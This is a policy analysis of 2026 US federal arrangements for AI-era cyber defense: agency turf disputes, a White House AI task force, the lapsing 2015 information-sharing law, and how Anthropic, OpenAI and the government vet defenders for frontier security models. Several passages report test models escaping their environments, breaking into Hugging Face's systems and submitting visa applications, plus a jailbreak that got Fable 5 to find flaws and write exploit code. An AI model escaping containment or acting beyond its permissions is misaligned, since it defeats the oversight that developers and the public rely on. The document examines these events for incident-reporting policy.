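By June the disagreement had become a dispute between Cairncross and Bessent. According to Axios, Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his White House allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. The clash deepened after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to withdraw its most advanced models. A White House spokesperson said Bessent and Cairncross were working closely together.

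A department head who hears from worried banks every day has good reason to act, but a coordinator can reasonably object when one department takes over a problem that also affects power plants and hospitals. The dispute matters to companies mainly because it leaves them unsure whose instructions will last. In May, Trump called off the planned signing of the AI order only hours before it was due to happen, and neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance that he would.

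Frazier suggested that Congress give the director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy, modeled on the powers of the US trade representative, and more say over cyber spending across agencies. That might prevent the next turf war, but it would not turn the office into an operations center. Trump's budget allowed for 85 full-time employees, while Politico's sources counted only about three dozen, compared with nearly 100 under Biden. The budget figure may include unfilled posts. Even 85 people could not write strategy for the whole government and also check vulnerability reports every day. The office could sensibly decide which agency runs a center, make the others cooperate, and leave the daily work to the agency it chose.

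### The NSA's two missions

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign computer networks, and protects the government's military and intelligence systems. It is probably the best qualified agency to judge a flaw found by AI, since its staff look for flaws in other countries' systems and defend American ones against people who do the same. The June order uses that skill by making the NSA jointly responsible, with CISA and Treasury, for classified testing of new models.

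Spying and defense conflict when a country and its adversaries use the same software. Suppose the power company from the earlier example reports the flaw in the compression library to the NSA. The agency's defenders would want the volunteers to write a patch at once. Its spies may know that a foreign military uses the library and want the flaw to stay unpatched for a few months. Federal rules govern when an agency may keep a flaw secret, but the power company would not see the decision and could not tell a slow investigation from a deliberate delay.

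Companies have reason to worry that an agency that collects software flaws could lose control of them, whatever it intended to do with them. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a Windows exploit that was widely traced to the NSA. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the WannaCry attack used the exploit, but many organizations had not installed it, and the attack disrupted hospitals across Britain.

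Supporters of a larger NSA role can answer that the agency has a separate defensive arm, the Cybersecurity Directorate, which already works with industry. The directorate gives defense contractors free security services and exchanges threat information with technology companies. It also reports security flaws to vendors. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious weakness in how Windows checked digital certificates, and publicly took credit for finding it.

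The reply is fairly convincing to defense contractors, who already depend on the Pentagon and face the same adversaries. It is less convincing to a foreign volunteer who maintains free software, or to an American AI developer with customers in Europe, because the defensive arm and the spies report to the same director.

AI developers have another reason to hesitate, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. In February 2026 the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on using its model for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center. The NSA also lost leaders in 2025 in what the Brennan Center called a politically motivated purge, though the agency escaped steep cuts. Its analysts would be very useful to a center run by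 someone else, especially if they provided intelligence about attackers without controlling the queue of unpatched flaws.

### A nonprofit with CISA as its partner

A member-run center needs no permission from Congress, and a new president cannot abolish it. Its members elect its leaders, so companies can replace them if the center mishandles their reports. The private coordination projects that preceded Gold Eagle show that industry can set up technical services quickly. If its members were willing to fund it, a nonprofit could also pay more than the government for people who know how to examine a model.

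The weakness of this design is that companies may prefer not to report incidents. After OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, AI firms disclosed a series of other cases in which models had escaped their test environments. The disclosures often came weeks or months after the incidents, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). A private center funded by its members might have heard sooner, but members that compete for customers would still have reason to delay reporting. If the largest developers paid most of the dues, they would probably also control the board that decides how to treat late reports.

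A nonprofit can't declassify intelligence or direct federal agencies either, so it would need a partner in government. CISA is the best choice. Its shortages are serious, but Congress can fix them with money and a confirmed director, whereas more money wouldn't change Treasury's duty to enforce sanctions or the NSA's duty to spy. Rebuilding CISA would take time because some specialists who left for private companies won't return. In the meantime, a nonprofit for AI developers could do most of the technical work, while CISA concentrates on passing warnings to infrastructure operators and adding what the government knows.

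The case for Treasury is strongest if CISA is never repaired. A department whose secretary the president listens to may achieve more than an agency without influence, even if only the agency has the right mandate. Still, Treasury would do more good by pressing for CISA's budget than by building a second CISA.

### The White House task force

None of these agencies runs the Super Intelligence Force, which has been the most active federal group on AI incidents since October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). It formed after AI executives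 signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day term that ends in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of AI models, Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The leaders divided the rest of the work among themselves, as described in Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026):

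| Leader | Task |
|---|---|
| Clayton, with Cairncross | Carrying out the September accord |
| Michael | Incident reporting and response |
| Kupor | Critical infrastructure |
| Ferguson | Law enforcement and responsibility |

Michael's job comes closest to the AI-ISAC. It includes creating ways for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", in which users get around a model's safeguards. The leaders have already told companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, although the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. One of the first incidents before the group involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

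The division of labor supports the experts who told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Kupor, the head of the personnel office, is responsible for infrastructure, while CISA, which has worked with power companies and hospitals for years, has no visible part. CISA may be contributing privately, and Kupor could help it by speeding up its hiring. But the reporting system that Michael, a Pentagon official, is designing will need an agency to run it permanently after the 120 days, and there is no public sign that CISA will take it on.

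On November 12, the task force discussed letting infrastructure operators report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but the discussion produced no new protection. The 2015 information-sharing law, which gives companies some legal protection, was due to expire on December 11, according to EconoTimes.

The task force's membership makes the promise harder to believe. Ferguson's commission can take companies to court, and Clayton said in October that the commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI. A lawyer who heard both the promise and Clayton's statement would probably advise a bank to wait until the protection is in writing.

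## Would companies share what they know with the government?

Congress tried to make it safer for companies to warn the government and each other about cyberattacks by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law gives a bank, for example, some written legal protection before it reports an attack, but in early December 2026 it was days from expiring. Even when fully in force, it had not persuaded many companies to use the government's own sharing system, partly because a warning mostly helps someone other than the company that sends it.

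### What a warning costs the sender

This example uses invented figures. Bank A discovers that criminals have broken into its network with a new method, and they will probably try Bank B next. Writing a report on the method and clearing it with lawyers costs Bank A $50,000. There is also a 5% chance that the report reaches a regulator or a plaintiff and leads to a case costing $4 million, which adds an expected cost of $200,000. For Bank B, the warning removes a 50% chance of losing $2 million, so it is worth $1 million.

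If Bank A sends the warning, the two banks together are $750,000 better off, but Bank A is $250,000 worse off. If the criminals strike Bank B first next time, both banks would gain from a habit of sharing, since each would spend $250,000 once and save $1 million once. But either bank would do even better by reading the other's warnings and sending none. ISACs discourage this because the same people deal with each other for years and notice who receives warnings but never sends any. This is harder to discourage on a federal portal with anonymous users.

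Legal protection alone may not persuade a company to share a warning. If it cuts the chance of a costly case from 5% to 1%, Bank A's expected cost falls from $250,000 to $90,000. The bank still loses money by sending the warning, so it needs another reason to do so, such as getting useful warnings in return.

An AI developer may have more to lose than a bank by sharing what it knows. Explaining how a model escaped its test environment can reveal how the developer builds and tests its models, and customers may blame the developer for the escape, though they wouldn't blame a bank for a fake invoice. These risks probably help explain why AI companies took weeks or months to disclose some of the escapes in 2026.

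### What the 2015 sharing law protects

The law covers two kinds of information, both defined in the U.S. Code (2017), though Congress has since moved the definitions to another section. A "cyber threat indicator" is information necessary to describe or identify a threat, such as a vulnerability, a method of getting past a security control, a trick that makes an employee let an attacker in, or the harm that an attack caused. A "defensive measure" is an action or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a rule that blocks a criminal's server. Congress excluded measures that damage or break into other people's computers, so the law does not protect a bank that hacks its attackers back.

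A company may share both kinds of information with any other company or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, regardless of other laws. The table is based on the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* and its sections on sharing with the government and on lawsuits.

| Subject | Rule | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a company for sharing or receiving the information | Covers the sharing, not the break-in |
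| Public records | Federal, state and local agencies must withhold the information from people who request it | Applies only to indicators and defensive measures |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange the information and help each other | Only to prevent, investigate or reduce a threat |
| Regulators | No government may use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them | Agencies may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules |
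| Trade secrets and legal privilege | A company keeps both when it shares with the government | The company has to mark proprietary material itself |
| Personal data | The sender must remove personal details that it knows have no direct connection to the threat | The sender may use software for this instead |

A recipient company must also respect lawful restrictions that the sender places on the information. That arguably gives a traffic-light label such as AMBER some legal weight between companies, beyond what their contracts give it.

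The protection from lawsuits covers only the sharing itself. A customer can't sue Bank A for sending out the criminals' server address, but can still sue it for the weak security that let them in. The bank's report could alert the customer's lawyer to the break-in, but the lawyer may also find out some other way.

Officials may use what they receive only for purposes listed in the law, including cybersecurity, preventing specific threats of death or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting crimes such as fraud, identity theft and espionage. Congress did not list sanctions violations by name, which should partly reassure the hospital that paid a sanctioned group and worries about telling the Treasury. However, the hospital may be able to describe the attack without mentioning the payment, so the law might not protect what its report says about the payment.

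A company also can't choose which departments see a report it sends through the automated process. Homeland Security has to pass it on to Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice, the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, a company that distrusts the agency gains less than it might expect by reporting to Homeland Security instead.

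Privacy was one of the main concerns when Congress debated the law. But inspectors general from seven agencies found that none of their agencies had shared unrelated personal information in 2023 or 2024, according to the intelligence community inspector general's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025).

### Does the law cover a weakness in an AI model?

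The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the law does not specifically address AI. A company with an AI problem has to fit it into definitions Congress wrote for computer networks.

Some AI problems easily fit the definition of a vulnerability, which is "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. A security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information. A model is software, and when a cleverly worded request makes a utility's customer service model reveal other customers' addresses, the request defeats a control on confidential information. The utility's report of the problem should therefore qualify.

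The hospital with the poisoned model also has a good case, because somebody tampered with the software in a way that corrupts patient information. If the model left out the allergy by mistake, with no attacker involved, the report might fall outside the law. The hospital usually can't tell which happened when it first notices the problem. It can point out that the definition of an indicator includes unusual activity that appears to indicate a vulnerability, but a cautious lawyer may want more.

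Legal protection is less clear for reports of jailbreaks. If a user jailbreaks a model and obtains instructions for making a weapon, the safeguards that failed protect the public rather than the computer system or its data, so they may not count as security controls. The White House task force wants AI developers to give early warning of jailbreaks, but the law would protect only some of those warnings and probably not others.

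Another difficulty is that the information-sharing law may not cover "distillation attacks," in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to train a copy. Congress excluded actions that only violate consumer terms of service, and a person who does this through ordinary accounts may have done nothing else wrong. Michael Daniel, the former White House cyber coordinator, now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said it could be argued that the law's definitions already cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to add distillation attacks. Adding them seems right, because companies will share more slowly if they first have to argue about whether the attacks are covered.

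### Reports through a university or the Treasury

To be protected from lawsuits, a company that sends indicators to the government by email, web form or automated feed also has to use the Department of Homeland Security's process. The exceptions are follow-up messages about an indicator the company has already shared and messages from a regulated company to its own federal regulator.

When Gold Eagle opened, part of its system ran through Carnegie Mellon University. K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that a report sent through a university platform counted as sharing with the federal government. The university might instead qualify as a private recipient, in which case the company's protection from lawsuits would not depend on the Homeland Security process. But the limits on regulators and the federal public records exemption apply to information the government receives, so a company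 would want to know whether they took effect when the university passed the report on.

This is less of a problem now that new reports go straight to Homeland Security through VINCE-NT, the platform CISA hosts. The old platform would accept reports for CISA only until November 17, 2026, according to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. A careful company would still want CISA to confirm that VINCE-NT and the Gold Eagle software are part of the process the law describes.

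Writing directly to the Treasury is riskier. The president can designate another department to run a second process, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and an explanation. Without a designation, a power company that emailed the Treasury about a flaw could lose its protection from lawsuits. A national bank that wrote to its supervisor within the Treasury, however, could probably rely on the exception for regulators.

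Congress barred the president from designating the Defense Department, including the NSA, to receive companies' cyber threat reports. The task force has nevertheless put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing incident reporting for AI. Developers would probably lose the law's protection from lawsuits if they had to file their reports on a Pentagon website, so Michael would do better to have them file with CISA.

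Companies have some other ways to get protection when they share information. K&L Gates mentioned the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which shields validated submissions from public records requests and use by regulators. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggested that the terms for joining Gold Eagle could include promises of protection. Those terms would bind the government, but probably not a customer who never signed them.

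Outside researchers who find flaws in other people's software have weaker legal protection. Since May 2022, Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors to decline charges for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent a software maker from suing or a state from prosecuting, and any administration can change it. If Gold Eagle wants reports from these researchers as well as from large companies, the 2015 law alone won't be enough.

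Shane Barney, a former chief information security officer at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was limited detail about what protections companies would get for voluntary reports to the clearinghouse. Those protections can depend on the wording of a report, the website that receives it and the date.

### Lapses and short extensions

Congress enacted the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for only ten years and has struggled to renew it. The law expired on September 30, 2025. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, warned that companies might share less cyber threat information without it. Congress revived the law on November 12, in the bill that ended a government shutdown, but only through January 30, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*. It then lapsed again for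 four days.

On February 3, President Trump signed an extension through September 30, 2026, that applied retroactively from the original expiration (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). That helped companies that had kept sharing, but a lawyer advising one in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would extend the law retroactively. In early September, another stopgap moved the deadline to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

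Information that companies share before the law expires stays protected afterward. If Congress let the law expire on December 11, a bank that reported on December 10 would keep its protection, while a bank that waited until December 12 might have none. This gives companies a reason to report quickly just before the law expires and then stop, which would weaken a warning system.

On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the information sharing law for ten years as part of the annual defense bill. They argued that defenders need the legal certainty to share information quickly because AI can find and exploit flaws "at machine speed". The House version of the bill included the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version did not, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

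The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul wants any long extension to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's top Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. Trump's own cyber officials have asked for a simple extension.

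On December 8, the House introduced a bipartisan bill that would fund the government through March 19 and extend the sharing law. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the law would expire at the end of the week unless Congress passed that bill or another extension. A long renewal looks more likely in 2027, when Democrats take over the Senate. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will probably lead the committee, co-sponsored Peters' bill for a ten-year extension.

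The lapses seem to have done less damage than some people feared. Daniel told Roll Call in October that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. Members of Daniel's alliance were already used to sharing, so they were probably the least likely to stop. The Congressional Research Service warned that the market for cybersecurity services between companies might collapse without the law, but the two lapses, one of six weeks and one of four days, were too short to test that. CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) argues more modestly that repeated short extensions undermine the certainty companies need to modernize how they share.

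When Gold Eagle opened in July, a senior White House official told reporters that it would be "fundamentally challenged" unless the law was renewed, according to The Record. The official was urging Congress to act, so had a reason to make the danger sound serious. The CERT Coordination Center had coordinated the disclosure of software flaws for 27 years before the law existed, and a company that reports a flaw in somebody else's product reveals fairly little about itself. The warning is more convincing for work that carries greater legal risk, such as getting competing banks to divide up their scans or asking a victim exactly how attackers used a flaw.

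### Automated Indicator Sharing

The best evidence on whether legal protection is enough comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, the free system that CISA runs under the law. Participants connect a server to it, and indicators then pass between machines automatically. Federal agencies, companies, ISACs, and state and foreign governments can join. The figures below come from the DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), and the latest available are for 2024.

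| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
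| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general had examined the collapse in a September 2024 audit. The number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns, The Record reported. That agency had supplied about 9 million indicators. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting or keeping organizations that supply data, and the auditors criticized gaps in the program's spending records. CISA partly blamed the other agency's departure for the drop, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

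The 2024 recovery also depended on a single participant. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and added more than 4 million indicators to each of the program's two main collections. All other participants together supplied roughly 2 million. If that company left, the total could fall almost as sharply as it did in 2022.

The number of participants fell by two thirds between 2020 and 2024. The law was fully in force during those years, so a lack of legal protection does not explain the decline. The electricity industry's center alone had about 1,800 members and partners in January 2024. The comparison is a little unfair, because an ISAC that joins the federal system counts as one participant and can pass indicators on to all its members. Still, 87 participants is a small number for a free service open to every company in the country.

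The quality of the information may be part of the explanation. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found that CISA had made limited progress in improving it. A server's address is of little use to a security team that doesn't know who used it, when, or for what. The system cost an average of $1 million a month, according to the 2025 report. If it cost the same in earlier years, each indicator cost about $15 in 2022 and a little over $1 in 2024. One company's bulk upload accounts for most of that drop, so the number of indicators is a poor measure of how many attacks the system helped to stop.

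The participants who spoke to the inspector general in 2025 found the system useful. But the auditors approached 135 organizations and only 10, none of them federal, gave feedback. Satisfied users were probably more likely to answer.

Even the Treasury did not use the system to receive indicators in 2023 and 2024, and in May 2024 it launched its own threat feed for financial institutions. The Treasury now manages Gold Eagle, and the feed has given it some experience of sending warnings to banks. But this history also makes it harder for the Treasury to urge companies to rely on one federal channel.

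CISA told the inspector general that it had no immediate plans to end the system, even if the law expired. It promised to finish a cost-benefit review by June 30, 2026, and planned to move the system onto a broader platform with more context for each indicator. More context would probably do more to bring companies back than another legal protection would.

### Two channels that closed in 2025

Companies tell officials things in meetings that they would not write on a form. From 2006 until March 2025, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave them a legal setting for these conversations. Groups that advise the federal government normally have to announce their meetings and open them to the public. The Department of Homeland Security exempted CIPAC from those rules, so power companies could discuss their weak points privately with officials and each other.

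When the department ended CIPAC, officials could still call a company or talk to its ISAC, but they lost their standard way to meet with a whole industry at once. The 2015 sharing law is not a replacement because it covers only indicators and defensive measures, and a meeting about which substations to protect first may involve neither.

CISA was working on a replacement for CIPAC in February 2026. Nick Andersen told reporters that CIPAC had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity and that the new framework would reflect changes in infrastructure security since 2006, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA also wanted to include operators that had no clear place in CIPAC, which might help AI developers. Private meetings make oversight harder, but without them officials will mostly hear what companies are willing to say in public.

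State and local governments lost federal funding for their information sharing center, MS-ISAC. CISA cut about $10 million from the center's funding in March 2025, then let its agreement with the Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, end on September 30, the day the sharing law first expired. Membership fees replaced the federal money. A large state can afford them, but a town with one IT employee may drop out, and other towns then lose whatever that employee would have reported. In the example of the two banks, the sender lost money on every warning. Membership fees add another expense without reducing that loss.

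The government has also been giving companies less in return. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds context to only some of the vulnerabilities it lists. Daniel blamed smaller staffs and budgets for both. A company that gets fewer useful warnings from the government has less reason to spend $90,000 on sending it one.

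Congress could require companies to share information instead of relying on them to volunteer it. A 2022 law will require certain infrastructure operators to report serious incidents and ransom payments once CISA finishes the rule. This would remove the advantage of staying silent, at least among companies that comply. But the Congressional Research Service points out that these reports cover attacks that have already happened and go only to the government, whereas the 2015 law lets companies and the government share warnings with one another before an attack.

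The same Congressional Research Service paper raises the option of requiring cybersecurity firms and cloud providers to share threat information. That would be more practical than requiring it of thousands of hospitals and water utilities. A security firm sees attacks on many customers at once, and it can usually describe an attack method without admitting a breach of its own network. The company that supplied most of the indicators in 2024, a cybersecurity platform, did so voluntarily.

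## Who decides today which defenders get frontier AI early?

AI developers make most of these decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI both stop their models from doing certain security work for ordinary customers, but relax those limits for defenders they have vetted. The federal government helps choose who may use Anthropic's models for the riskiest work. For part of June 2026, federal officials also decided which companies could use both developers' newest models at all.

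### Anthropic's partners and applicants

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding vulnerabilities to release widely, so it gave access by invitation through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organizations.

By early June the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the program to about 150 more organizations based in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It looked for organizations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to fill a small number of places, since fixing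 a flaw in a widely used product protects everyone who uses it. But a rural hospital could never qualify, and would depend on its suppliers qualifying.

Anthropic now offers two versions of its strongest model. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable 5.2, but its safeguards pass many security questions to a weaker model. Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer of these limits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The application process dates from October and has three tiers. The table summarizes them from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

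| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malicious software, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks that test a system's defenses, and writing exploits | Organizations, with up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organizations, with up to 25 users | None |

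The lowest tier is open to small operators. The town water utility with one IT employee would have to prove its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it has certain protections in place. Until December 15, 2026, those protections are a second login step and replacing API keys (the credentials that let other software use the model) every seven days. After that date, the utility would need a phishing-resistant login method and could no longer use long-lived keys. An employee who already looks after all the utility's technology might need help with that, but it is far easier than showing that 100 million people depend on the utility's software.

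Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company with its own testing team must show that its testers are skilled and that it has an established security program, such as by holding a recognized certificate or having run a paid bug bounty for a year. A firm that tests other companies' systems can instead show one of several credentials, including full membership in FIRST, the association that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol.

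Anthropic says it may refuse an organization if it can't confirm who the applicant is or if the applicant's main business isn't cyber defense. It considers whether somebody could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might use the model for other purposes. Refused applicants can try again after seven days. The program page describes no appeal to anyone outside the company, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

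Anthropic reviews every new application for the top tier together with the US government. The company does not say which agency takes part or whether officials can veto an applicant. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without new approval for current models, so Anthropic's choices in April and June still affect who has the widest access.

Some defenders can benefit from Mythos without using it directly. In August, Anthropic began running its code-scanning product on Mythos 5 for customers on its enterprise plans and working with security companies to build the model into their products (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A customer of such a product receives, for example, a list of suggested patches and cannot ask the model for an exploit, so Anthropic has less need to vet the customer. This may be the easiest route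 for hospitals and utilities that already buy security services, though a supplier then decides what the model does for them.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started more openly. In February 2026, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in which individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals on security work, while teams that needed more could ask to join an invitation-only program. By April, OpenAI was expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it said it did not think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria. OpenAI named US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler among the participants. It does not appear to have published a later count, so nobody outside the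 company can say how many defenders the program reached.

The program, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some of OpenAI's general models for work such as analyzing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity and is for teams that write exploits or test systems by attacking them. When the tiers launched in August, OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. The specialized model in the Red tier completed 95% of them, and the general model in the Blue tier completed 2%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI designed the test, which measures whether a model goes along with a request, not how useful its answer is.

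Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Blue also doesn't reduce refusals on all of the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, keeps its ordinary safeguards for Blue users, and only organizations with Red approval can get fewer refusals from it. Organizations need another approval on top of Red to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most capable specialized model.

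OpenAI decides on each application itself and warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. It weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is hard to reconcile with April's promise of objective criteria. A company that sells security software to thousands of customers can meet it more easily than a county hospital, which mostly protects its own patients.

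### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump's June 2 order added a federal process for models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. Section 3 gave Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to set it up. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

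The process starts with a classified test of a model's cybersecurity capabilities. The agencies also set the threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". The director must consult several other officials, including the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. The agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn its model's result without seeing the whole test. A hospital that wants the model may never learn why the government considers it dangerous.

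The rest depends on developers' cooperation, because the order describes a "voluntary framework". Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of companies on October 1. In August it asks the government whether the model is covered, and the NSA's director decides that it is. The developer can then let the government use the model for up to 30 days before the companies get it, starting on September 1 at the earliest. The government has to protect the developer's secrets during that time. The developer and the government work together to choose the companies, which the order calls "trusted partners". On October 1 the partners can start searching their systems for flaws.

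Under the order, the government can preview a new model up to 30 days before the partners get access. The order sets no date for the general release, so the partners could have the model a week or a year before everyone else.

The White House said only that the choice of partners should promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not specify the number of partners, their industries, or who prevails if the developer and the officials disagree. On paper, the developer would prevail because it can decline to take part. Section 3 also states that it does not authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model.

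### What section 2(c) promises small operators

Section 2(c) gave CISA until July 2 to issue directives and guidance that would "facilitate access" to security tools, sometimes including covered frontier models, for local governments and small operators such as rural hospitals. These organizations are less likely than large banks and software companies to have staff who can fill in an application and lawyers who can read the terms.

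CISA has little power to deliver this. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but neither section lets it order a developer to accept a hospital. Section 3 doesn't reserve any partner places for the operators that section 2(c) names. As one of the three agencies in charge of the framework, CISA could argue for including them when the government and a developer discuss the list. It could also explain the developers' existing programs to them and help a utility meet the login requirements. This help would probably be more useful to most small operators than a place on the list, because they rarely write their own software and couldn't do much with a month's head start.

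### The June withdrawal

The first big test of the government's role came ten days after the order, before any of the section 3 arrangements were in place. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

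The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected the same evening that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that no leading developer could release a new model if every such finding led to a recall. It did say that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and transparent process.

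Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique on other models, and all of them could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. The government may have had other reasons it did not share, but based on public information, the episode looks like an overreaction to a minor finding.

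On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier that month. Around 100 organizations regained it first, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and Anthropic said they were all in the United States. Partners abroad had to wait, although some maintain software that Americans use.

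The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government, among other things, earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and participation in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.

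For those two and a half weeks, the government took the two new models away from defenders to keep attackers from using them. Some of the partners had been searching power, water and hospital software for flaws. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the interruption set back their work. They may still have been able to use the older Mythos Preview, which the directive did not cover.

### GPT-5.6 and its twenty companies

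OpenAI also had a new model ready that month and had been showing it to the White House for weeks. Chief executive Sam Altman discussed it with Lutnick on June 24, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, the same day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for some partners, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

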